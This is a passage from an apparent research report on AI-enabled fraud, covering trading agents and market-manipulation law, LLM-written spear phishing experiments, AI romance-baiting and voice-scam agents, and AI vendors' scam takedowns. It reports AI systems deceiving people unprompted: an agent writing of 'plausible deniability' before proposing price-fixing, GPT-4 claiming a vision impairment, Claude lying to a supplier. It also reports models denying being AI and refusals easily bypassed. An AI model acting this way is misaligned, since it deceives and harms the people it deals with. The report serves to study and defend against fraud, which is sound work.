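Less than two hours later, with Nvidia at $150 to $151, Left had sold everything he had bought before the tweet, for a profit of at least $960,000. The price had risen only about a third of the way to his target. It closed at $154 and fell to $144 the next day. Prosecutors put his total profit from such trades at at least $21 million.

Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* notes that the government's case did not depend on Left's reports being untrue. His defence was that he had published opinions in good faith and had no duty to disclose his trades. He testified, "Everything I wrote was what I believed to be true," according to Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question*. Even if he sincerely believed Nvidia was worth $165, that would not have rebutted the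 charge that he misled people about the trades he was about to make.

Left had also published a disclaimer saying that he may trade at any time. Edwin Dorsey, a newsletter publisher who attended most of the trial, told Institutional Investor (*After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*) that prosecutors objected to the word "may" because Left knew he would trade. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, argues that the judge's instruction on half-truths wrongly applied *Omnicare*, a case about a company's registration statement, to a commentator who did not owe his readers the duty a company owes investors. Muddy Waters has nevertheless changed its own disclaimer to warn that it may close "possibly all" of its position on publication.

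The conviction may not be final. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that the jurors filled in an outdated verdict form and found Left guilty of an 18th charge, lying to a federal agent, that was never part of the trial. Judge Virginia Phillips scheduled sentencing for 31 August 2026. Left faces up to 25 years on the scheme count and 20 on each of the others. He plans to appeal and told Semafor that the case is important to free speech (*Short seller Andrew Left will appeal fraud conviction*).

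Two other cases involved people who promoted shares online. In *SEC v. Gallagher*, a civil case, a jury found a trader liable for recommending penny stocks on Twitter while secretly selling into the demand he had created. In *United States v. Constantinescu*, the Fifth Circuit revived criminal charges in October 2025 against traders accused of misleading their followers about their own trading. Those charges had not led to a conviction when the jury convicted Left. Gallagher's liability and Left's conviction both support treating a recommendation as fraud when its author misleads readers about his own plans, but an appeals court could still narrow that theory in Left's case.

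A trading firm could lower this risk with a prominent notice that its software may sell all its shares within minutes of posting about them. The notice would deal with the undisclosed plan to sell, but not with a false claim about a drug.

Bloomberg Law points out that in all three cases the government relied on private messages as well as on public posts and trades. (A co-author of the article had helped prosecute Constantinescu.) Byrd's trader sent no private messages, and its settings are only numbers. An agent built on a language model may leave written evidence closer to Left's message about fast money, as Fable 5 did when it wrote of "plausible deniability" before proposing a price agreement. But that text is evidence of the software's plan, not of what anyone at the firm knew.

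Some courts accept a repeated pattern of praising a share and then selling it as evidence of fraudulent intent. This inference is reasonable for a person, who is unlikely to do this thirty times by accident. A program like Byrd's could arrive at the same pattern simply because it was profitable. The pattern is much stronger evidence against the firm if someone there noticed it and left the program running.

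### "Ought to have known" in the EU and the UK

The EU Market Abuse Regulation prohibits spreading information about a financial instrument that the person responsible knew, or ought to have known, was false or misleading. A regulator therefore doesn't need to prove that anyone meant to deceive. The trading firm could have checked a public register of approved drugs before its agent posted, so it would struggle to argue that it had no reason to know the truth.

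The regulation also treats scalping as manipulation. Scalping means taking a position in an instrument, voicing an opinion about it in the media and profiting from the effect on the price, without properly disclosing the conflict of interest at the same time. "We own Halden" discloses part of that conflict, but a regulator could argue that the important part was the waiting order to sell at $4.50.

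These are administrative rules, enforced mainly with fines. EU countries must also treat serious cases as crimes, but only when they are intentional. *Deepfakes, financial stability, and EU regulation* (Kuźnicka-Błaszkowska, 2026) calls the existing EU framework "fragmented, reactive, and ill-suited" to manipulation with fabricated media. That criticism applies less when a firm's agent posts from the firm's own account, because the regulator knows which firm to question.

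The UK kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU, including the words "ought to have known". UK criminal law is narrower. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, a person commits an offence if they make a statement that they know is false or misleading in a material respect, make such a statement while reckless about whether it is, or dishonestly conceal material facts. They must also intend to induce someone to trade, or be reckless about whether they might. The maximum sentence is ten years. Recklessness in English criminal law normally requires that the person saw the risk, so a manager who never imagined that the agent would post about drug approvals would probably not be guilty.

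The table shows how these rules apply to the false post about Halden if the agent wrote it unprompted and nobody at the firm read it before the shares were sold.

| Law | State of mind required | The unread Halden post |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 (US, civil) | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, severe recklessness | Depends on how obvious the danger was when the firm gave the agent an account |
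| Section 9(a), false statements (US) | Purpose of inducing a trade, and knowledge or reasonable grounds to believe the statement false | Purpose is hard to show |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) (US, SEC cases) | Negligence | A good case if the firm took no reasonable precautions |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1348 (US, criminal) | A knowing scheme to defraud | Probably no offence |
| Market Abuse Regulation (EU, and the UK version) | Knew or ought to have known | A strong case, since the firm could have checked |
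| Financial Services Act 2012 (UK, criminal) | Knowledge, recklessness or dishonest concealment | An offence only if someone saw the risk |

### Manipulation that nobody intended

Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, thinks agents threaten the basis of the US rules. In *Agentic AI and securities law*, Hall (2026) writes that the law of manipulation has always been "built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". In another article in the same series, he describes a "direct collision" between agents that plan and act over long periods and a legal regime that depends on working out who decided what, and why. In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, Rauterberg (2025) reaches a similar view from studies he and his co-authors did of trading algorithms. He calls the problem "serious and imminent" and makes a provisional case for reform. The studies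 partly inspired a draft bill in Congress, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act.

Hall's argument is most persuasive for manipulation by trading alone. Spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, can differ only in intent from honest trading by someone who changed their mind. Byrd showed in earlier work that a learning program can discover spoofing by accident. A false post is easier to deal with because anyone can check, for example, whether a drug has won approval without knowing the author's intent. Regulators can therefore start from an objective wrong, though intent still matters for the penalty and for most US charges.

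Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, is more concerned with criminals who use AI deliberately, for instance to fake a video of an executive. In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he proposes that regulators change the penalties for financial firms so that firms benefit from managing AI risks, and that they update disclosures, inspections and stress tests to cover AI. He also proposes that small investors favour long-term passive investments.

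The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* gives more detail on the penalties. Lin wants the SEC and the Justice Department to seek heavier penalties for AI-related misconduct and to be lenient with firms that tried to prevent it. He would adapt the "culpability score" from existing sentencing guidelines. The score rises with aggravating factors and falls if the firm has a sound compliance programme. Critics of regulation by enforcement say it leaves firms guessing and punishes similar conduct unequally. Lin accepts the concern and says regulators should publish clear guidance alongside the penalties.

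Heavier penalties would give firms a reason to watch their agents, but penalties apply only after someone has proved a violation, so they don't solve the problem of missing intent. Passive investing would protect savers from a false story about a single company like Halden, which would be a tiny part of a broad fund, but it wouldn't protect people who still trade the share.

Recklessness is a more direct reply to Hall. A firm that rewards a program only for profit, lets it trade, and gives it an account that other investors read has created an obvious incentive to mislead them. Since Byrd's paper appeared in February 2025, a specialist trading firm would struggle to claim that nobody could have foreseen the result. A private investor who rents a ready-made agent could make that claim more convincingly. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) discusses this kind of fault as "deployment-based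 culpability". The law firm Jones Walker concludes from that paper that a defendant gains less by pointing to the machine's autonomy than by showing how it limited the agent's authority, what it tested and what it logged.

Duties to supervise go further, because a regulator can enforce them without proving that anyone was reckless. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that EU rules already require investment firms to test trading algorithms before use, monitor them in real time and keep records. The EU's markets regulator holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others. In the United States, the model-risk guidance that bank regulators issued in April 2026 does not cover AI agents. By statute, the SEC can punish a broker for failing to supervise "another person" who commits a violation, but software is not a person.

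Ordinary monitoring could also miss the scheme. Ren and colleagues point out that an order record still shows what an agent bought or sold, but no longer shows why. A compliance officer who sees only the orders would find nothing odd in the sale of 100,000 Halden shares. The firm would need to keep posts and trades in one log and have a person check any factual claim before publication. It could also stop the agent from selling for a day after it posts; Nvidia was back at $144, almost where it had started, the day after Left's tweet.

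## Emails that trick people into giving up identity details

Identity fraud by message starts with a lie about who is writing. Market manipulation doesn't require that lie, since a trading firm's agent can post a false story about a drug under the firm's own name.

Suppose an insurance broker called Corley has 400 customers and no record of their dates of birth. The owner tells an AI agent to update the customer records. Corley collects premiums from customers' bank accounts, so the agent can see where each customer banks. It emails all 400 customers, posing as their bank's security team, and 30 reply with their date of birth. The emails would be the same whether the owner wanted to borrow money in the customers' names or only wanted complete records and never imagined that the agent would pose as a bank.

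### Four stages

Identity fraud by message has four stages: learning about the target, building a pretext, obtaining the details and using them.

The sender needs the target's name, an address and preferably a fact that makes the message relevant, such as an employer or a current project. A language model can search for these details, exclude pages about other people with the same name and write a short profile.

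A model can choose a plausible sender and a reason for writing, then produce a fluent message in almost any language. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to rate emails without telling them that the study was about AI. Participants found emails that a model had written using public social media data less suspicious than real spear-phishing emails (fraudulent emails aimed at a particular person) and, on average, less suspicious than the harmless emails in the test.

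The target then gives up the details in a reply or on a web page linked in the email. If the target hesitates, a model can answer questions and keep the conversation going.

A criminal might use the details to apply for a loan as the victim or to pass a bank's identity check. A model can help complete the forms, but the experiments described below all stop before this stage because going further would be committing the crime. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in a Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2025) that criminals increasingly use AI throughout the fraud cycle.

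### The 2024 spear-phishing experiment

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers recruited mainly around universities. They expected targeted marketing emails and had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups.

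| Group | How the researchers produced the email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Generic email | Adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Human expert | One email about research jobs, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| AI | A separate email for each person, based on a profile the AI had compiled | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, but a person could correct the profile or the text | 56% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o researched the targets and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails; both models are now old. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Each automated email cost about four cents. The researchers did the same work by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes each, or roughly $20 of labour at the average US wage the paper uses. Human checking and correction added under three minutes per email and made no measurable difference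 to the click rate.

With about 25 people in each group, a click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 71%. The experiment shows that a few cents' worth of computing could beat ordinary spam by a wide margin, but it doesn't show that the AI matched an expert who had studied each target, because the human expert wrote one email for everybody. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a version of the study published in a journal in June 2026, reports the same click rates and is not a new trial.

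In tests by Heiding and colleagues, the models never refused to research a target. Most refused explicit requests for a phishing email, but the researchers easily got past these refusals. They explain that a good phishing email and a legitimate one can differ only in the sender's intent.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails when asked how suspicious each one was and shown the sender's address. It didn't wrongly flag any legitimate emails, but the test included only 18 of those, so the true rate of false alarms could have been as high as about 15%, which would be too high for an office email filter.

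### Older volunteers and chatbots in 2025

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a test of phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California, conducted with Reuters journalists. The volunteers knew only that the study was about email. Each received one to three messages, and 12 (11%) clicked a link.

The rate per email was lower, at 4.5% (12 clicks from 268 emails). For comparison, Carrier Management cites the security company Proofpoint, whose clients fooled their own employees with 5.8% of the test emails they sent in 2024. The groups are very different, but there is no sign in these figures that the older volunteers were unusually easy to fool or that the AI emails were unusually good. The volunteers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew about the study.

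Reporters generated several dozen emails with chatbots and, as a criminal group might, picked the nine that seemed most likely to work. Meta AI's emails drew the most clicks and ChatGPT's drew none, but the reporters hadn't designed the test to compare chatbots.

The researchers also made 240 requests to six models for scam messages. Some requests were openly fraudulent and others were disguised. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help, while each of the other four complied with at least one type of request at least 70% of the time. Reuters found that a chatbot could refuse a request and then fulfil the same one minutes later in a new session, so a fraudster who is refused can try again.

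### The 2026 trial with 7,741 university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which was part of the security training at a German university. Given only an email address, the software searched the web, summarised what it found, picked a sender and wrote an email. Each email took about 45 seconds and cost around three cents. A senior security researcher wrote 100 more by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

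| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

(The 10.0% is a share of emails sent. As a share of emails delivered, like the other figures, it would be 10.4%.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI nearly tripled the click rate. That probably overstates the effect, because the groups contained different people. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most people who got a generic one had none. The researchers did send generic emails to 600 people with public information, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the email and on how much the web revealed about them. Those rates average about 6%, so among similar people personalisation seems to have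 somewhat less than doubled the rate. (BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from the Berlin institute that led the study, gives a factor of 2.4 for personalised AI emails over generic ones. In the paper, 2.4 is how many times more clicks the human's personalised emails got than the AI's.)

About 6% of the people with the most information online clicked on a personalised AI email, compared with 12% to 13% of those with less. The researchers suggest that the model paraphrased long profiles so heavily that the specific details disappeared. This group clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else, which fits that explanation. In this study, having only a little information online therefore didn't protect people.

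The human writer did far better than the AI, unlike in 2024. But this time the human studied each target, and the AI consisted of small open models that could run on a single graphics card. Stronger models were available, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in an informal trial. Staff had also been warned about phishing a week before the first emails. The weaker models and the warning probably lowered the AI's click rate. The university had told its spam filter to let the emails through, which could have raised the rate, but perhaps only slightly, since the filter caught only one of 3,949 emails in a separate check.

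### What a click shows

Heiding and Lermen describe the 12 volunteers who clicked the link as "compromised", although it only opened a page that told them about the study. A click shows that the pretext overcame a person's first doubts, but not that the person would have entered a date of birth or that anyone could have used it.

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) measured how many people clicked a phishing link and how many then entered information. A university sent 9,129 employees a simulated phishing email, written by either GPT-4 or a communications professional, with a link to a page that asked for information. Of those who received an AI-written email, 12.15% clicked and 5.38% entered data, so a little under half of those who clicked disclosed something. The figures for the human-written emails were close, at 10.92% and 4.77%.

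That share depended heavily on the pretext. About half of those who clicked also entered data when GPT-4's email appeared to come from their own supervisor, but only about one in five did when it offered a job. Comparing two scams by click rate alone can therefore be misleading. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyses an older set of tests at another university, which used emails not written by AI. The click rate was similar, at 12.47% across 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. In the campaigns that also counted passwords, only 2.99% of recipients entered one.

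No one knows how often disclosing identity details leads to a loss. To estimate the profits of phishing, Heiding and colleagues had to use a figure from legitimate marketing, where the median rate at which clicks become sales is 2.35%. At their 54% click rate, 1,000 emails would bring 540 clicks and, if the marketing figure applied, about 13 paying victims. The real number could be much higher or lower.

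Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician who volunteered for the Reuters study, clicked on an AI-written offer of discounts and couldn't explain why. The previous Christmas, he had gone further with a real scam, giving his card details in reply to an email about a delivery fee. His bank blocked the $200 charge, but the criminals still had his card number. An experiment that counted only money lost would have recorded that fraud as a failure.

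### US offences before anyone replies

Looking people up online is generally lawful, but the federal identity theft statute, 18 U.S.C. 1028, may already apply if the searcher is planning a crime. It punishes anyone who knowingly possesses another person's "means of identification" without lawful authority and with intent to commit a federal crime or a state felony. That term includes names and dates of birth, so on a literal reading a list of names gathered for a fraud could be enough. A defendant would answer that nobody needs authority to hold a name from a public website.

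The law that most closely fits such an email is 15 U.S.C. 6821, which Congress wrote for pretexting. The U.S. Code's *Fraudulent Access to Financial Information* forbids obtaining a financial institution's customer information about another person by making a false statement to the institution's staff or to its customer. It also forbids attempts, so the sender breaks the law by sending the email, before the customer reads it. The information must be something the bank holds because of its relationship with the customer, which would normally include a date of birth, since banks usually record one when they open an account. The FTC enforces the ban against people whom no other regulator covers, and a knowing and intentional violation is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

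The sender's reason for wanting the information doesn't matter under this law. If Corley's owner had told the agent to pose as the bank only because customers answer their banks quickly, the owner would have broken the law even without planning to steal anything. The law, which is part of the *Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act*, also bans asking someone else to get the information by lying, but that ban covers requests made to "a person". An AI agent isn't a person, so a prosecutor would do better to treat the false statement as the owner's own.

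In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court limited wire fraud to schemes aimed at traditional property interests. A date of birth probably isn't one. But an owner who plans to use customers' dates of birth to borrow in their names is trying to obtain money, and the wire fraud is complete once the owner sends an email across state lines to further that plan.

The FTC's impersonation rule, a civil rule in force since April 2024, forbids posing as a business or a government body in any way that matters to the recipient. A sender who poses as a bank breaks the rule even if nobody replies. The FTC can seek refunds for victims without proving what the sender knew. To obtain civil penalties, it must show that the sender actually knew the conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances fairly imply the sender knew.

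### Aggravated identity theft after *Dubin*

When a customer replies with the details, the sender has obtained the information under section 6821 and possesses a means of identification under section 1028. Using it can lead to a charge of aggravated identity theft under section 1028A, which adds a mandatory two years in prison to the sentence for certain other crimes. Those crimes include wire fraud and criminal violations of section 6821, but not the possession offence in section 1028, so a prosecutor can't add the two years by charging only that offence and section 1028A.

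The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dubin v. United States* (2023) narrowed section 1028A. David Dubin helped to run a company that billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, for psychological testing. On a $338 claim, he overstated the qualifications of the employee who had done the test. Because the claim included the patient's Medicaid number, prosecutors said he had also committed aggravated identity theft. The Court pointed out that, on that view, a waiter who serves flank steak but charges the customer's card for filet mignon has committed aggravated identity theft too.

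The Court rejected this reading and held that the misuse of someone's identity must be "at the crux" of what makes the conduct criminal. Dubin lied about who had done the testing and what it was worth, and the patient's number was just part of the billing. The opinion contrasts this with a pharmacist who takes a patient's details from the files and opens a bank account in the patient's name, a fraud that consists of pretending to be the patient.

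An owner who applies for a loan with a Corley customer's name and date of birth is in the same position as the pharmacist. If Corley only uses the dates of birth to calculate premiums, it isn't deceiving anyone about who the customer is, so section 1028A probably doesn't apply. The email contains the most obvious impersonation in the case, but it doesn't fit the section easily either, because a means of identification has to identify a specific individual and the email impersonates a bank. Prosecutors would have a better argument if the agent signed it with the name of a real bank employee.

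### The UK Fraud Act

One offence in the Fraud Act 2006 covers much of this in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain, cause someone a loss or expose someone to a risk of loss. The person must know that the representation is, or might be, untrue or misleading. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

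The UK fraud offence doesn't require anyone to believe the lie, so a fraudster who sends 400 emails posing as a bank has committed it even if every customer deletes the message. US wire fraud is similar, but it also requires a wider scheme and a message that crosses a border.

The UK offence has the same gap as wire fraud because "gain" and "loss" cover only money and other property. An owner who orders the bank story only to complete Corley's records lies to customers but may not intend anyone to gain or lose property. UK law has no general counterpart to section 6821 to fill that gap. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. That offence fits a caller who tricks bank staff better than an email that gets customers to disclose their own details, and the only penalty is a fine.

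The UK has no separate offence of identity theft. Prosecutors can instead use section 6 of the Fraud Act, which punishes possessing any article for use in a fraud. Articles include electronic data, so a file of 30 dates of birth would qualify if its owner meant to use them to borrow money in other people's names.

### Corley's 400 emails under each law

In the table, the "fraudulent owner" told the agent to pose as the banks and intends to take out loans in customers' names. The "unaware owner" asked only for updated records and hasn't seen the emails.

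| Law | When the offence or violation is complete | Fraudulent owner | Unaware owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC impersonation rule | When the email poses as the bank | Violation, with penalties | Possible violation by Corley, but penalties are hard to justify |
| 15 U.S.C. 6821 | On sending, as an attempt; on a reply, in full | Crime | No crime without knowledge and intent; a civil case is possible |
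| Wire fraud | On sending, if the plan is to get money | Crime | No intent to defraud |
| 18 U.S.C. 1028 | On possessing the details with criminal intent | Crime, at the latest when a customer replies | No criminal intent |
| 18 U.S.C. 1028A | On misusing a person's identity as the core of a listed crime | Crime once the owner applies for a loan as a customer | No listed crime |
| UK Fraud Act, section 2 | On making the false representation | Crime, even with no replies | No dishonesty |

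Three of the US provisions and the UK offence can apply to the fraudulent owner before any customer replies. The 30 replies make the case easier to prove and probably make the sentence longer.

The unaware owner's position changes once they learn how the agent got the dates. Keeping the dates would then mean knowingly holding information that Corley obtained by deception, and using them would make it harder to argue that the firm wanted nothing to do with the trick. The owner should delete the dates, tell all 400 customers that the email didn't come from their bank, and keep the agent's log. If nobody at Corley was at fault, the firm's liability for the emails is a question of attribution.

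### Evidence that an agent would choose the pretext itself

Plenty of evidence shows that a model will help a user who wants to commit fraud. In all the phishing experiments, people decided to send deceptive emails and the models carried out the plan. In the trial by Czybik and colleagues, the model chose the sender and the topic for each target, but it chose from invented identities that the researchers had supplied for that purpose.

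There is much less evidence that an agent with an innocent task would pose as someone else. The best-known example dates back to OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which describes a test where the model needed a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. This was a pretext, and nobody had told the model to use it. But the testers had set up the situation, and GPT-4 was asking for help with a puzzle, not for anyone's personal details.

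Claude Opus 5.5's lie to a supplier in Andon Labs' vending-machine games was also unprompted, but it was about prices rather than the sender's identity. The two cases make Corley's agent believable, but no published experiment or incident appears to show an agent impersonating a bank to collect identity details after being given a routine office task.

Researchers could test this fairly easily with invented customers, some of whom ignore polite requests from a broker but answer their bank at once. The researchers would have the agent complete the customers' records and would count how often it wrote under a false name. They would also have to vary how closely the customers resembled real people, in case the agent detected the test.

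A firm like Corley can act before the results are in. The software that connects the agent to its email account can lock the sender's name and address and add Corley's signature to every message. The agent could still claim in the text to write for a bank, so a second check should hold back any email that mentions one. For recipients, Heiding and Lermen recommend cryptographic proof of who sent a message, which would let a customer's email program check the sender without judging how convincing the email sounds.

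## Scam conversations and phone calls conducted by AI

Proof of who sent an email would help a customer spot a fake bank, but it does little for someone who has chatted with a stranger every day for three weeks and now thinks of them as a friend. The stranger never claimed to be a bank, and by the time money comes up, the victim is relying on the relationship.

A conversation also lets a scammer recover from mistakes. A scammer can't change a phishing email after sending it, and a recipient who doubts it will probably delete it. In a chat, the scammer can answer the doubt, drop a story that isn't working, and use what the victim said earlier to sound caring. But someone has to write the replies, so 400 conversations take about 400 times as much work as one, whereas emailing 400 people takes hardly more work than emailing one. Labour is therefore the main cost of this kind of fraud, and a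 language model that can keep up one side of a conversation could remove most of that cost.

### Who does the typing in a romance-baiting scam

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, a fraud with three stages. Scammers first message large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. They then spend weeks or months becoming a friend or romantic partner to the rest. Finally, they persuade the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform, which displays invented profits and later blocks withdrawals.

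Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in these operations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Of the workers, 115 had held low-level jobs, and most of those were survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

In one scam operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages of the scam. They followed scripts and played invented characters. One survivor had posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask for details. Once a victim trusted them, workers had to pass the conversation to a senior colleague, who handled the money. Gressel and colleagues conclude that 87% of scam labour is suitable for automation, although the figure comes from that one operation.

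The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024. All 34 people they interviewed after that said staff used ChatGPT every day, mostly to polish and translate messages and to draft replies from the chat history. The researchers found these people through charities and personal contacts, so the answers may not be typical of the whole industry. Some operations were testing whether one worker could run several AI-written chats at once, but nobody described a scam that AI conducted from start to finish.

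The main obstacle was cost, since insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. Managers also kept the last stage for their most skilled people, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. Neither obstacle will protect the public for long, because models are getting cheaper and police can raid a building full of workers more easily than they can find a program.

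### A week of chatting with a person and an AI

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could build trust by itself. They recruited volunteers, mostly through a university, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least fifteen minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' techniques, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with software that made it text more like a human. Both followed plans based on real scammers' playbooks but kept the chats platonic. The volunteers thought both partners were people.

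The 22 volunteers who finished the week filled in standard questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner and how connected they felt. On average, they trusted the AI more, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about seven times in a thousand. The difference was clearest on emotional trust. It was small enough for chance to explain on reliability and on a scale designed for online contacts. Volunteers also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages.

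On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which represented the step where a scammer sends a victim to a fake investment platform. The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human with 18% (about four).

This comparison is weaker evidence than the trust scores. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own story, so some volunteers may have preferred the second app. Chance alone would produce such a gap between one time in thirty and one time in six, depending on how many people installed both. The apps were also free, so the 46% doesn't indicate how many people would have sent money.

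The AI outperformed human partners who had only a day or two of training. Workers in a scam compound may have months of practice and face violence if they miss their targets, so an experienced scammer might have done better. On the other hand, the researchers expect university volunteers to be harder to fool than the people scammers usually look for.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It may also be much easier to decide which of two acquaintances is an AI than to suspect a single stranger. Some volunteers had had doubts during the week. One asked the AI partner whether he was using AI to answer, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot a volunteer's name, an apology was enough to settle the matter. If people can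 recognise an AI once they know to look for one, a timely warning might protect them better than their own suspicions.

The experiment depended on deceiving volunteers about a friendship, which an ethics board approved because they would have behaved differently if they had known. The researchers screened them for distress, reviewed the chats twice a day, told everyone the truth at the end and offered to delete their data. They reported no harm, but after a week of non-romantic chats one volunteer said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," and another described the AI's company as "almost addictive". A study lasting months, as real scams do, would be hard to justify, so the best evidence on longer relationships may have to come from records of actual fraud.

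### Why filters miss friendly messages

Asking a chat partner "Are you a bot?" is an obvious precaution. Gressel and colleagues gave their own agent's instructions to Claude 3.7, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then asked each model several versions of the question. None of the models admitted to being an AI in any of 300 attempts. An honest answer would have ended many scams, but the models followed the instructions of the person who had set them up instead of answering truthfully.

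AI companies also offer filters that scan messages for harmful content. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 98% of the tax scams and 76% of the online shopping scams that the researchers generated for the test. It flagged only 2% of the romance-baiting chats, and always for the wrong reason. Tax scams contain threats and demands, while the first weeks of romance-baiting consist of compliments and questions about the victim's day, which a friend might also send.

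The researchers suggest that filters should examine whole conversations for warning signs, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. That could work where one system handles the whole conversation. In scam compounds, however, a senior colleague takes over before the victim pays, so a company whose model wrote the earlier, friendly messages might never see the request for money.

### Automated phone calls

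Other scams take only minutes, such as when a caller claims to be from the bank and tries to get a password before the victim has time to think. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) built agents on GPT-4o that could talk on a call while operating a web browser. The researchers ran each scam five times, playing a trusting victim and checking on real websites whether the scam had worked.

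| Scam | Successful calls | Average length of a successful call | Average cost of a successful call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a Gmail login | 3 of 5 | 112 seconds | $0.28 |
| Stealing an Instagram login | 2 of 5 | 77 seconds | $0.19 |
| Transferring cryptocurrency | 2 of 5 | 122 seconds | $0.12 |
| Transferring money from a bank account | 1 of 5 | 183 seconds | $2.51 |
| Posing as the tax authority to obtain a gift card | 1 of 5 | 86 seconds | $0.17 |

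Overall, the agents succeeded in 9 of 25 calls, or 36%. The rates for individual scams are very uncertain, because with one success in five calls, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 70%. In many of the scams, most failures happened because the agent misheard a username or password. In the bank transfer, which took 26 actions, it also had trouble with the bank's complicated website. During the one successful transfer, five actions failed, and the agent retried each until it worked.

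These results are now mainly of historical interest. Fang and colleagues expected later agents to do better, and mishearing a password is the sort of error that better models make less often. But their victim was ready to believe anything, so they didn't test persuasion. *ScamAgents* (2025) also uses simulated calls, which can't show how often an automated caller would convince somebody who had no reason to cooperate.

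Gressel and colleagues measured trust but didn't attempt a theft, and Fang and colleagues tested the theft with nobody to persuade. Neither kind of experiment covered a complete scam, in which an agent would have to keep a suspicious person on the line while it worked through the bank's website. A success rate for the complete scam would be much more useful than either result alone, but measuring it would mean trying to steal from people who hadn't agreed to take part.

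### Scam networks that used ChatGPT and Claude

Companies that sell access to AI models can read what scammers ask the models to do, so their reports are the best evidence of what AI contributes to real fraud. But the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases it publishes as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse.

In 2025, scams that used AI were usually run by humans, with AI as an assistant. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes criminals who added AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably operating from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and impersonation.

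A network that OpenAI shut down in 2026 still relied on people to run its scams. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), it was probably based around Poipet, a Cambodian city that press reports have linked to scam compounds. Its members ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and also posed as police officers collecting fines. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to produce images of forged passports and legal notices. People operated the fake profiles, sent the messages and decided when to ask for money. Nothing in the report suggests that AI chose the victims.

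The scammers' messages suggest that they contacted hundreds of people and that some victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses. Staff also used ChatGPT to record workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. Some of the people who sent the messages may therefore have been victims themselves, with little say in decisions.

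OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators wrote some messages with ChatGPT and left others to an automated chatbot. In February 2026, OpenAI called this combination unusual.

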